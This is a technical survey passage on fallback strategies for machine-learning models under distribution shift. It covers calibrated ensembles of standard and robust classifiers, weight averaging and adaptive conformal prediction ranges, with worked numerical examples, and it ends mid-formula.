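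The benefit of a temporary fallback depends on how quickly the system notices the shift. Suppose the custom model's error rate jumps to 40% after a shift, then falls by 5 percentage points with every 100 new labels. The language model is wrong 20% of the time, so the custom model catches up after 400 labels. If one input in ten receives a label, this takes 4,000 inputs. The language model's advantage shrinks steadily from 20 points to zero, averaging 10 points, so switching immediately prevents 0.10 × 4,000 = 400 errors. If the system needs 1,000 inputs to notice the shift, it fails to prevent 175 of those errors.

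Switching back to the custom model at the right time requires labels from the new distribution and predictions from both models on the same inputs. The custom model therefore has to keep running while the system ignores its output. Stage returns to its local model without a separate decision. As new queries replace old ones in that model's training pool, its uncertainty about similar queries should fall, and the gate then flags fewer of them.

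Small models can also keep learning while a language model handles the harder inputs. *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* (2024) tested this on film reviews, reordered so that longer reviews or new categories of film arrived later. Accuracy was about 91% without a shift, and neither reordering lowered it by more than 0.54 points. These shifts are mild because only the order of the reviews changed.

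### When broad knowledge transfers

On some tasks, a language model with no training examples is hard to beat. *AssayBench* (2026) is a benchmark based on laboratory experiments with cells, with a shift between its training and test experiments. It reports that training a model to outperform the leading language models was difficult. Combining three language models improved on single ones, but adding data from the most similar training experiments led to overfitting.

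A model trained on broader data can also misjudge cases that depend on how a specific task is labelled. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) compared language models with an ensemble trained on labelled conversations. Without examples, the language models relied on a general notion of what is suspicious and flagged harmless approaches. The ensemble generalized better because it had learned the human labellers' criteria. Giving the language models a few examples narrowed the gap.

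The language models still recognized many of the frauds that the ensemble missed, so it matters which conversations they check. The ensemble raised 27 false alarms and missed 23 malicious conversations. A language model that checks only the alarms can remove some of the 27 but can't catch any of the 23, because it never receives them. The researchers suggest sending it some of the conversations that the ensemble clears instead. A simple routing rule based on votes made use of the language models' knowledge only when the ensemble had few training labels, which fits the pattern that broader training data matter most when local data are scarce.

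For data in tables, developers can use a tabular foundation model, which reads a set of labelled rows along with the new case and predicts without further training. This suits a new site with few examples. After a shift, though, the labelled rows may still reflect the old relation between inputs and outcomes, and the model's predictions will then reflect it too. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that developers built existing models assuming that training and test rows come from the same distribution.

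When a fact has changed recently, a small amount of new data is more useful than a much larger, older collection, so the fallback can be the smaller model. *Dynamic Model Switching to Mitigate Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a large model that lacks recent information with a smaller one trained on recent text. A switch estimates whether the large model's knowledge is out of date and, if so, picks the small model.

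### Cost and inspection

*Poodle* (Strassenburg, Glavic and Rabl, 2026) estimates the cost of using a language model for a recurring task. Replacing the model with a small custom one cut computing time by a factor of up to 7.5 compared with a self-hosted language model, and saved more than $2,200 per million requests compared with a leading commercial one. If a gate normally sends 5% of requests to a fallback priced at $2,200 per million, the fallback costs about $110 per million incoming requests. A shift that sends every request to the fallback raises that cost twentyfold, and the operator needs enough capacity to handle the surge.

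Models trained on broader data can be too slow for some uses. In *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026), a language model diagnoses faults from sensor readings, but only after an uncertainty trigger fires. One model took 4.5 seconds per call and another took 14.4. Those delays are acceptable for scheduling maintenance, but not for Redshift, where even a tenth of a second is too long for many queries.

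The same study shows why operators need to check a broad model's output. Of 1,600 diagnoses, 93% scored well for how closely they followed the data. In 99 of the others, the language model rated the severity as low or medium although the anomaly score was high. The researchers classed 20 cases as safety-critical because the rating could hide a failing component. They recommend escalating such cases automatically, which in effect adds a second fallback.

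Developers can avoid some of the cost and risk by using language models only before deployment. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) uses language models to analyze the weaknesses of an existing fraud detector and propose explicit rules to correct them. The developers test and calibrate the rules, then add them to the detector's score without changing the detector, so they can remove the rules later. On an older detector in commercial use, rules calibrated on one month of data improved precision (the share of alerts that were real fraud) for the next seven months, while the detector caught the same share of all fraud. The benefit of any single language model varied widely between datasets, but pooling the rules from three models limited this variation.

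## Standard and robust classifiers combined

Stage runs its slower model only on the queries its gate flags. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) instead run two classifiers on every input and average their predictions, so they need no separate gate. The main model is a standard classifier, which learns any pattern that lowers its error on the training data. The fallback is a robust classifier, whose training discourages it from relying on patterns that may not hold elsewhere.

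Standard and robust classifiers have advantages on different inputs. A standard bird classifier may use the water in the background to recognise waterbirds. This helps on photographs like those in training but causes errors when a waterbird stands on land. A robust classifier that ignores the background avoids those errors but loses a useful clue on ordinary photographs. Robust training therefore often raises out-of-distribution accuracy but lowers in-distribution accuracy.

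### Calibration and temperature scaling

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Neural networks are often overconfident, partly because training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the class scores even after the network classifies every training example correctly.

Temperature scaling, which Ziomek and colleagues compared with TrustMix, divides the class scores, z, by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

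**p = softmax(z/T), where softmax(z)_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).**

A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so temperature scaling never changes a single model's prediction. Developers usually choose the T that minimises the NLL on validation data. Kumar and colleagues instead choose a T for each classifier that makes its average confidence equal its accuracy on in-distribution validation data, using only 500 examples and no OOD data. They then average the two classifiers' probabilities with equal weight.

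Calibration can change the pair's prediction. Suppose the standard classifier gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a waterbird, and the robust one gives it 20%. The robust classifier is already calibrated, but the standard one is overconfident and needs a temperature of T = 2, which halves its scores. With two classes, halving the scores takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, or 75%. If the pair averages the two probabilities, calibration lowers its estimate from 55% to 47.5%, and it no longer predicts a waterbird.

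| | Standard | Robust | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 90% | 20% | 55% | Waterbird |
| After calibration | 75% | 20% | 47.5% | Landbird |

With two classes, averaging the two classifiers' probabilities always gives the same prediction as the more confident classifier. This is also the best switching rule when there is no penalty for switching, as long as each classifier's confidence is a good estimate of its chance of being correct. With more classes, the average can also pick a class that both classifiers rank second. For example, if one classifier gives three classes probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and the other gives them 5%, 45% and 50%, the second class has the highest average.

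### The robust models and the datasets

Kumar and colleagues took their classifiers from earlier research, which had used five ways of making a model robust.

| Robust model | Datasets | What changes in the OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Omits extra inputs, such as climate or location, and has additional pretraining | Landcover, Cropland, CelebA | Region, or faces with hats |
| Trains only the last layer of a pretrained network | Living-17, Entity-30, DomainNet, CIFAR-10 | Subtypes of each category, or image style |
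| Uses CLIP without training it on the task | ImageNet (three OOD tests) | New photographs, artistic renditions or sketches |
| Aligns the network's features across training domains | iWildCam | Locations of wildlife cameras |
| Gives more weight to training examples that break a misleading pattern | Waterbirds, MNLI, CivilComments | The misleading pattern reverses |

CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions from the internet. It classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "photo of an apple". Its robustness comes from broad training data, whereas in most of the other pairs robustness comes from restricting what the model learns or uses.

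### Accuracy on ordinary and shifted data

The first eleven OOD tests involve natural shifts. In the other three, researchers chose or built the data so that a pattern from the training data leads to the wrong answer.

| Classifier | In-distribution, natural | OOD, natural | In-distribution, all | OOD, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% | 88.6% | 64.3% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% | 86.9% | 74.6% |
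| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% | 90.0% | 74.7% |

On natural shifts, the ensemble is more accurate than either classifier, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD). Over all 14 tests, its OOD accuracy is almost the same as the robust classifier's. Judging from the averages, it scores about 75% on the three tests with reversed patterns, where the robust classifier scores 83% and the standard one 61%. A developer who expects such reversals would get higher OOD accuracy from the robust classifier alone.

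A common alternative is to choose the two classifiers' weights by their combined accuracy on in-distribution validation data. Over the 14 tests, this method reaches 72.1% accuracy out of distribution, compared with 74.7% for the calibrated ensemble, although Kumar and colleagues report that the two methods' in-distribution accuracies differ by at most 0.2 points. In-distribution data tend to favour the standard classifier, so the tuned weights can give it too much influence after a shift. On artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, tuned weights give about 64% accuracy, while an equal average without calibration gives 77.5%.

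An equal average of uncalibrated probabilities reaches 73.1% over all the tests, so calibration adds 1.6 points. On natural shifts, more than half of the improvement comes from DomainNet, where calibration raises OOD accuracy from 78.7% to 86.1%.

Any two models may gain from averaging, so Kumar and colleagues also combined calibrated classifiers of the same type on six datasets.

| Pair | In-distribution | OOD |
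|---|---|---|
| Two standard | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| Two robust | 89.7% | 76.2% |
| One of each | 91.8% | 76.5% |

The mixed pair beats two robust classifiers by only 0.3 points OOD and loses to them on three of the six datasets. Its main benefit is in-distribution accuracy, which is 2.1 points higher.

### Why the average works

The ensemble may do well on OOD inputs because the robust classifier is more confident there and therefore has more influence on the average. In 13 of the 14 OOD tests, the classifier with the higher average confidence is also the more accurate one. The exception is Landcover, where the classifiers identify types of land from satellite measurements and the OOD test uses data from Africa. The robust classifier is less confident than the standard one on that test (66% against 72%) but more accurate (60.4% against 55.7%), and the ensemble still reaches 60.8%.

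Average confidence can be misleading because the ensemble compares confidence on each input separately. The next table shows the probability that each classifier assigns to the correct class in an invented two-class example. A prediction is correct if this probability exceeds 50%.

| Input | Standard | Robust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 45% | 75% | 60% |
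| 4 | 30% | 75% | 52.5% |

The standard classifier has an average confidence of 79% but is correct on two of the four inputs. The robust classifier has an average confidence of 70% and is correct on three. Averaging their predictions gives the correct answer on all four, because whenever they disagree, the correct classifier is more confident.

Kumar and colleagues explain the in-distribution gain with a simplified model. They assume that all classes are equally common and that, once the true class is known, one classifier's output carries no information about the other's. If both are calibrated, Bayes' rule gives

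**P(class | both outputs) ∝ P(class | standard output) × P(class | robust output).**

Multiplying these probabilities is the same as adding the class scores, and no other way of combining the two outputs has a lower error. Adding scores and averaging probabilities always give the same prediction with two classes, but can give different ones with more. Kumar and colleagues found averaging probabilities somewhat more reliable OOD, while *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) found averaging scores more accurate for its ensembles, even after calibration.

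For OOD inputs, the result depends on what happens to the patterns that the standard classifier uses:

- **They weaken.** If both classifiers become overconfident by the same factor, correcting this would divide all their scores by the same number, which would not change the winning class. The ensemble is still at least as accurate as either classifier.
- **They disappear.** The standard classifier no longer favours any class, so the robust one decides. In Living-17, for example, the training images of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the test images show brown bears and polar bears. A feature such as a sloth bear's shaggy mane may then be absent.
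- **They reverse.** The standard classifier favours wrong classes, and the ensemble's accuracy falls between those of the two classifiers. This happens in Waterbirds when the backgrounds are swapped.

The ensemble can also do worse than the robust classifier if the proportions of the classes change substantially.

Real shifts do not fit these cases exactly. After calibration on ordinary data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on out-of-distribution data is 11.3 points for the standard classifiers and 6.8 for the robust ones, so they do not become equally overconfident. Later studies also find that calibration on ordinary data transfers poorly. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that, for satellite images under heavy cloud, temperature scaling barely changed one model's calibration error, from 0.400 to 0.403. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections can make calibration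 worse under severe shift.

The ensemble needs only the relative confidence of its two classifiers to be informative, but even this can fail. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), a task-specific model tends to be overconfident under shift, while a foundation model's raw probabilities are nearly uniform. A plain average would then mostly follow the task-specific model. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibrating the models before averaging them gives better calibration under shift than calibrating the average, although it often worsens in-distribution calibration.

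### Averaging weights instead of outputs

When one classifier is a fine-tuned copy of the other, developers can average the networks' internal weights instead of their outputs. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data for a specific task. With θ₀ for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the combined model has the weights

**θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.**

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced this method, called WiSE-FT, for models such as CLIP. Averaging the outputs instead produced a similar pattern but required twice as much computation.

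Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, compared both methods on ImageNet and five shifted versions of it.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 81.3% | 53.7% |
| Average of outputs | 82.2% | 60.2% |
| Average of weights | 82.5% | 60.6% |
| Average of outputs, α chosen for each image | 82.3% | 61.8% |

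Both kinds of average beat the two original models on in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) images, but a smaller trade-off remains. In-distribution accuracy was highest at α = 0.5 and OOD accuracy at α = 0.3. Using α = 0.3 lowered in-distribution accuracy by 3.6% from its peak, while using α = 0.5 lowered OOD accuracy by 1.6%.

The method in the last row of the table reduces this conflict with a soft gate. The gate stores the training images that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the original model gets wrong. The closer a new image is to these examples, the more weight the fine-tuned model receives. TrustMix also sets its weights by distance, but it measures distance from all the training data, whereas this gate is meant to identify inputs on which the fallback is likely to fail.

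Later work confirms that averaging can improve both kinds of accuracy. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested three language models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Averaging their weights with the original ones raised their scores on the fine-tuning task, for example from 6.81 to 7.10 out of 10 for one model, and preserved more of their general knowledge. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since fine-tuning fits some of the noise in its training data and averaging reduces the effect of that noise. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in a test on bird images, averaging the weights equally raised one score on held-out data from 71.6 to 82.3 and the score on the target task from 91.1 to 91.5. A second held-out score rose only from 13.7 to 15.1.

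Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works only if the original model is useful on the task. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that an equal average helped on DomainNet, where CLIP does well without fine-tuning. On iWildCam, the fine-tuned models did better without averaging. CLIP's accuracy there without fine-tuning is only 8.7%, according to *StarFT* (2025).

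The best α is also hard to choose without OOD labels. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) notes that its comparison varies α on the evaluation data, so the results show the available trade-offs, not a choice a developer could make in advance. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) chose α on in-distribution data. Its training method, DiVE, reached 63.2% OOD accuracy without averaging, while an earlier fine-tuning method reached 62.3% with averaging. Both had an in-distribution accuracy of 82.5%. Averaging DiVE's weights with the original ones raised OOD accuracy by another 0.3 points. Better training therefore provides some of the benefit of averaging, but it does not remove the trade-off. In *StarFT*, a stronger penalty on misleading patterns still raised OOD accuracy but lowered in-distribution accuracy.

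### The cost of two models

Running an ensemble of two equal-sized classifiers on every input takes twice the computation of running one. A gated system that sends 10% of inputs to a fallback of the same size takes 1.1 times the computation of one classifier, ignoring the gate itself. If the fallback needs 20 times as much computation as the main model, the ensemble takes 21 times the main model's computation and the gated system takes 3 times.

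Averaging weights leaves only one model to run, but it requires two networks with the same architecture and compatible weights. It does not directly apply to the Landcover pair, because only the standard classifier takes climate data as an extra input. Self-training, in which a model learns from predicted labels for unlabelled data, also produces a single model. On Landcover, Cropland and CelebA, it averaged 76.8% OOD and 88.5% in-distribution, compared with 76.6% and 89.1% for the calibrated ensemble. Self-training needs a large amount of unlabelled data, while the ensemble needs none. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a single model to imitate the ensemble, but leave this to future work.

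## Running quantiles and self-correcting prediction ranges

A calibrated ensemble has its temperatures fixed before use and gets no feedback on its later mistakes. In many tasks, though, the true outcome arrives soon after the prediction. For example, when a trip ends, a system can compare the actual duration with its estimate. A fallback can use this feedback to correct itself, even if nobody knows what has changed.

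One simple way is to track a quantile. The 80% quantile of trip durations, for example, is the duration that 80% of trips do not exceed.

### A quantile that follows the data

A running estimate of a quantile needs no record of past trips. It rises after each outcome above it and falls after each outcome at or below it. For the quantile at level p, with step size η, the additive rule is:

**Outcome above the estimate: Q ← Q + ηp**

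**Outcome at or below the estimate: Q ← Q − η(1 − p)**

If a share u of outcomes lies above the estimate, the estimate rises by ηp for those outcomes and falls by η(1 − p) for the rest, so its average movement is uηp − (1 − u)η(1 − p) = η(u − (1 − p)). This is zero when u = 1 − p. With p = 0.8, each rise is four times as large as each fall, so the estimate settles where one outcome in five lies above it. The ratio of the steps determines the quantile, so η affects only how fast the estimate moves.

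The slides *Towards dynamic quantile function models for anomaly detection* (Jacobs, Patel and colleagues, 2022) give a multiplicative version, which multiplies the estimate by 1 + λp if the outcome is above it and by 1 − λ(1 − p) otherwise. The steps grow with the estimate, so the same λ works for trips of 20 minutes and of 20 hours, but the quantile must be positive. The slides use running quantiles to detect attacks on computer networks. If the 90% quantile of a traffic measure rises while the 85% quantile does not change, a small group of machines may be infected.

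The table shows two running estimates of the 80% quantile over ten invented trips, with a bridge closing before trip 6. Both estimates start at 20 minutes. With η = 5 and λ = 0.25, the additive rule adds 4 minutes or subtracts 1, and the multiplicative rule multiplies by 1.2 or 0.95.

| Trip | Duration (minutes) | Above both estimates? | Additive estimate after trip | Multiplicative estimate after trip |
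|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | No | 19 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 17 | No | 18 | 18.1 |
| 3 | 22 | Yes | 22 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 19 | No | 21 | 20.6 |
| 5 | 16 | No | 20 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 31 | Yes | 24 | 23.5 |
| 7 | 34 | Yes | 28 | 28.1 |
| 8 | 29 | Yes | 32 | 33.8 |
| 9 | 36 | Yes | 36 | 40.5 |
| 10 | 30 | No | 35 | 38.5 |

In the first five trips, the additive estimate rises once by 4 minutes and falls four times by 1 minute, so it returns to 20. The multiplicative estimate ends slightly below where it started because 1.2 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.98. This bias disappears as λ shrinks. After the closure, four trips in a row exceed both estimates. The multiplicative estimate climbs faster and overshoots further because its steps get larger as it rises.

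### Tracking outcomes or tracking errors

A fallback can predict a quantile of recent outcomes. The running median gives a single estimate, and the 10% and 90% quantiles give a range. This fallback ignores the inputs, so a broken sensor or an unfamiliar road affects it only by changing the outcomes. The estimate then follows the outcomes, which a constant default cannot do. Both fallbacks give long and short trips the same prediction. Quantiles that are updated separately can end up in the wrong order, and Jacobs and colleagues point to update rules that prevent this.

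The developer has to decide which outcomes update the estimate. If the fallback answers only flagged trips but every trip updates the estimate, the estimate tracks the wrong distribution, since flagged trips may take longer than others. Updating the estimate only on flagged trips fixes this, but if the gate flags one trip in ten, the estimate needs about ten times as many trips to adapt.

The other use is to track a quantile of the main model's recent absolute errors and extend a range that far on either side of each prediction. If the 90% quantile is 8 minutes, a prediction of 40 minutes becomes a range of 32 to 48 minutes. Long and short trips keep their different predictions, and the system needs no gate because every prediction gets a range. The predictions do not become more accurate, but the user gets a guarantee about how often the range will miss the actual time.

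### Conformal ranges, fixed and adaptive

Conformal prediction gives such a guarantee when new data are exchangeable with old data. In the simplest form, called split conformal prediction, the developer sets aside some labelled examples, the calibration set, and records the main model's error on each. With 99 recorded errors and a target of 90%, the width is the 90th smallest error. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is no larger than this width at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds for any model, but it fails once new errors tend to be larger than old ones. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) reweighted the test data of nine regression tasks along the main direction in which the inputs vary. Even small shifts of this kind often pushed coverage below its 95% target.

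Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 to correct the range during use. It keeps the recorded errors but changes which quantile of them sets the width. Let α be the target miss rate, such as 10%, and let miss_t be 1 if outcome t falls outside its range and 0 otherwise. The range uses the quantile at level 1 − α_t, and after each outcome

**α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t).**

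With γ = 0.02 and a target miss rate of 10%, a miss lowers α_t from 10% to 8.2%, so the next range uses the 91.8% quantile. A hit raises α_t by 0.2 points. If α_t falls below 0, the range becomes infinite, and if it rises above 100%, the range is empty. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, note that performance depends heavily on γ. A small γ slows adaptation, while a large one can make coverage oscillate.

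Quantile tracking applies the additive rule directly to the width, q:

**q_{t+1} = q_t + η(miss_t − α)**

A miss widens the range by η(1 − α) on each side, and a hit narrows it by ηα. Unlike adaptive conformal inference, quantile tracking needs no stored errors and can reach a finite width larger than any past error. If the largest stored error is 10 minutes and trip predictions start to miss by 30, adaptive conformal inference cannot give a finite range that is wide enough until some of the new errors enter its store.

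### Why long-run coverage approaches its target

The guarantee of quantile tracking follows from counting. Suppose every error lies between 0 and B, and the starting width does too. Adding up the updates over T predictions gives

**q_{T+1} − q_1 = η × (number of misses − αT).**

The ten trips above illustrate this identity. There were five misses, three more than the two that would match the 20% target miss rate, so the additive estimate rose by 5 × 3 = 15 minutes, from 20 to 35.

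The width cannot drift far. Once it reaches B, no error can exceed it, so the next outcome is a hit and the width falls. If it drops below 0, the range is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and the width rises. It can therefore overshoot either limit by at most one step and always stays between −ηα and B + η(1 − α). The left side of the identity is then at most B + η in size, and dividing by ηT gives

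**|miss rate − α| ≤ (B + η) / (ηT).**

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) states this bound in terms of the number of misses. The right side shrinks to zero as T grows, so long-run coverage approaches its target for any bounded sequence of errors. The same bound holds for any T consecutive predictions because the width always stays within its band.

The next table applies when the target is 90% and no error exceeds 60 minutes. The last column covers the case where the width is 10 minutes when every error suddenly becomes 30 minutes.

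| Step η (minutes) | Widening after a miss | Largest gap from target, 1,000 trips | Largest gap from target, 10,000 trips | Misses in a row after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 6.1 points | 0.61 points | 23 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.3 points | 0.13 points | 5 |
| 15 | 13.5 | 0.5 points | 0.05 points | 2 |

The proof requires no assumptions about the main model, the inputs or the order of events. It would hold even for a model that always predicts zero, although the ranges would be very wide. The guarantee carries over from one distribution to another, but the estimated width does not. A width of 8 minutes learned in one city may be far too small in the next, and the system has to learn the new width from outcomes that fall outside its ranges. The rule only limits the number of these misses.

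### What a correct average can hide

Coverage can average 90% and still be much lower for some trips. Suppose 20% of trips take place at rush hour. If the ranges contain the actual durations of only half the rush-hour trips but all the remaining trips, coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. Tracking a separate width for rush hour would correct this, but each width would then be based on fewer trips.

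A rule that gives an infinite range for nine of every ten predictions and an empty range for the tenth also meets the 90% coverage target exactly, whatever the data, but its ranges are useless. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, note more generally that ranges can satisfy the long-run guarantee without using any information about the data.

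Quantile tracking approaches this rule when its steps are too large. With η = 1,000 minutes, a miss widens the range by 900 minutes, and the next nine hits narrow it to nothing, which causes another miss. The number of misses is guaranteed to stay within about one of the target, but none of the ranges are useful to the user. Coverage is therefore informative only together with the width. A system can also abstain when a range is too wide to be useful.

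The opposite problem is the lag after a jump. With η = 1, the system in the table misses 23 times in a row. If errors later return to 10 minutes, the range narrows by only 0.1 minutes per trip and stays too wide for about 200 trips. The extra hits while the range is too wide bring the average back to 90%, but they don't help the travellers whose trips fell outside the range. If errors stay at 30 minutes, the system never makes up for the early misses, though their share of the total shrinks as more trips arrive.

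The method also depends on receiving outcomes promptly. If durations reach the system 30 trips late, the first 30 trips after a jump use the old width. The guarantee covers only predictions whose outcomes the system eventually receives, so a city that records durations only for taxis has no guarantee for other cars.

### The cost of a strict count

The number of misses would vary by chance even if the ranges were perfect. Suppose each range has exactly a 10% chance of missing, independently of the others. Over 10,000 predictions, the expected number of misses is 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000) = 30. Quantile tracking with η = 5 keeps the number within 13 of 1,000, so it has to widen and narrow its ranges in response to chance variation in the misses.

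Gui and colleagues measured the cost of this. They considered data whose distribution never changes and added up, over all predictions, the gap between each range's actual chance of success and the target. Split conformal prediction has a total gap of order √T, because its estimate of the right width improves as data accumulate. They then asked how small the total can be for a method that also keeps its miss rate within a constant times T^(−b) of the target on every possible sequence of data. The answer changes at b = 1/2:

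- **For b up to 1/2**, the constraint does not raise the order of the cost. The best method still achieves √T.
- **For b above 1/2**, the total gap is at least of order T^b, even if the method knows the true distribution.

Quantile tracking with a constant step has b = 1, so its average gap per prediction never shrinks to zero, even on stable data. A developer can instead shrink the step over time. For example, η_t = 5/√t gives b = 1/2. Gui and colleagues show that this rule has a total gap of order T^(3/4) on stable data, which is still larger than the achievable √T. To reach √T, they use ordinary split conformal ranges and override them only when the number of misses is about to leave the permitted band.

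Smaller steps also weaken protection against a real shift. With η_t = 5/√t and errors of at most 60 minutes, the gap after 10,000 trips is guaranteed to be at most 13 percentage points, instead of 0.13. By then the step has shrunk to 0.05 minutes, so widening the range by 20 minutes would take more than 400 misses. A strict guarantee on the miss count protects against shifts that may never happen, but it makes the ranges unsteady while the data are stable.

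### Discarding or revising old errors

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the quantile level but usually leaves the stored errors unchanged, which Jun and Ohn identify as a cause of slow adaptation. The stored errors come from earlier versions of the model. If the model has since learned that trips take longer, the large errors it made while learning remain in the store and keep the ranges too wide.

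Their method, RetroAdj, recalculates every stored error whenever a new outcome arrives. For each past example i in a recent window, it asks how far off the current model would be if it had been trained without that example. Retraining the model once per example would take too long, but for some regression methods there is a shortcut:

**error without example i = (y_i − ŷ_i) / (1 − S_ii)**

Here y_i is the outcome, ŷ_i is the current model's prediction, and S_ii measures how strongly the prediction for example i depends on y_i. If the model predicts the average of ten outcomes, S_ii is 1/10. An outcome 9 minutes above that average is then 10 minutes above the average of the other nine.

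The shortcut works for kernel ridge regression and similar methods, in which each prediction is a weighted sum of past outcomes. It does not apply directly to most neural networks, which lack this structure. For n stored examples, the shortcut reduces the computation per step from order n⁴ to order n². Jun and Ohn report coverage close to the target, with ranges up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods.

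Liang and colleagues' method, DriftOCP, instead tests for drift and uses the results to update the set of past errors that determines the width. It handles both sudden jumps and gradual change. They judge it by the same kind of total gap as Gui and colleagues, which penalizes the useless rule. In every ten predictions, that rule's nine infinite ranges each have a gap of 0.1 and its one empty range has a gap of 0.9, for a total of 1.8, while perfect ranges have a total of zero. DriftOCP's total is the smallest possible up to a logarithmic factor. The proof assumes that successive data points are independent, which trips in the same traffic jam would not be. The counting argument does not need this assumption.

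### Fixed ranges on new engineering conditions

Prediction ranges cannot correct themselves without observed outcomes. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven datasets with a coverage target of 95%. The tests used a random split, a mild shift in which the test data overlapped the training data but had a different mix, and a severe shift.

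On five datasets, the severe shift was pure extrapolation. The models predicted the strength of concrete older than any in training, the heating load of buildings with more glazing, a power plant's output in hotter weather, and the resistance of yacht hulls and the wear of a ship's gas turbine at higher speeds. On the other two datasets, the shifts were a new type of fault in jet engines and an air-quality sensor's first winter.

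The table gives average coverage over all seven datasets for six of the methods. Widths are averages under severe shift, as a share of the full spread of outcomes.

| Method | Random split | Mild shift | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, boosted trees | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile regression, boosted trees | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
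| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Ensemble of five neural networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| NGBoost (trees that predict a distribution) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 0.15 |

The 11 methods that always gave a finite range averaged 46% coverage on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two. Only three of the 11 were conformal, so the result concerns fixed ranges in general. Coverage fell most where the models' errors grew most.

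Calibration did not help the tree models on the heating data because the conformal correction widened their ranges by an amount learned where the trees were accurate. The trees had learned an average load of 22.8 kWh/m² for buildings with 25% glazing and predicted the same for 40% glazing, where the true average was 25.4, so their ranges contained only 2–4% of the outcomes. On the ship data, a Gaussian process reached full coverage with one kernel, but its ranges were twice as wide as the spread of outcomes.

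The twelfth method was weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to recorded errors from inputs similar to the new ones. When too few recorded inputs are similar, the prediction range becomes infinite, which Lawal and colleagues count as abstention. The range was infinite for 98% of inputs in the extrapolation datasets.

Exchangeability can fail even without a shift in conditions. The jet-engine data contain many measurements of each engine. When the researchers split individual measurements at random between training and calibration, the model was trained on measurements from the same engines used for calibration, so its recorded errors were too small. Split conformal coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%. Keeping all of an engine's measurements in the same set avoids this.

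Lawal and colleagues tested no adaptive method, but they suggest the air-quality sensor as a natural test. They trained the models on data from before December. The Gaussian process's coverage dropped to between 69% and 74% in December and stayed there until March. Running quantiles could widen the ranges within days, as long as an accurate instrument next to the sensor keeps supplying the true values. But a cheap sensor is most useful where there is no such instrument, and the ranges there would stay fixed.

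### A case with immediate outcomes

Predicting the cost of a call to a language model is a better fit, because the true cost is available as soon as the reply ends. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a system that forecasts how many tokens (word fragments) a call will use and blocks calls that might exceed a budget. The forecast includes an upper limit that should hold for 90% of calls. Besanson set this limit using short conversations, then applied it to 29,314 replies from long ones.

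The fixed limit held for 98.8% of replies, which was too cautious and would have made the system block calls unnecessarily. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.02 lowered the figure to 90.0%. A shift can make fixed ranges too wide as well as too narrow, and adaptive conformal inference corrects both errors.

The 90.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because any forecast, however poor, would have passed this test. In adaptive conformal inference, α_t plays the role of the width and stays between roughly 0 and 1, so the counting argument limits the deviation to (1 + 0.02)/0.02 = 51 misses, or less than 0.2 percentage points over 29,314 replies. The number of affordable calls that each limit blocks would better measure its usefulness.

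### Widening ranges in advance

When outcomes arrive too late to help, a developer can widen the ranges before any shift occurs. Cauchois and colleagues assume that the new distribution of errors lies within a chosen distance ρ of the old one. One of the distances they allow is half the average squared relative change in the probability of each error size. A range that uses the quantile at level L of the old errors then has a coverage of at least

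**L − √(2ρL(1 − L))**

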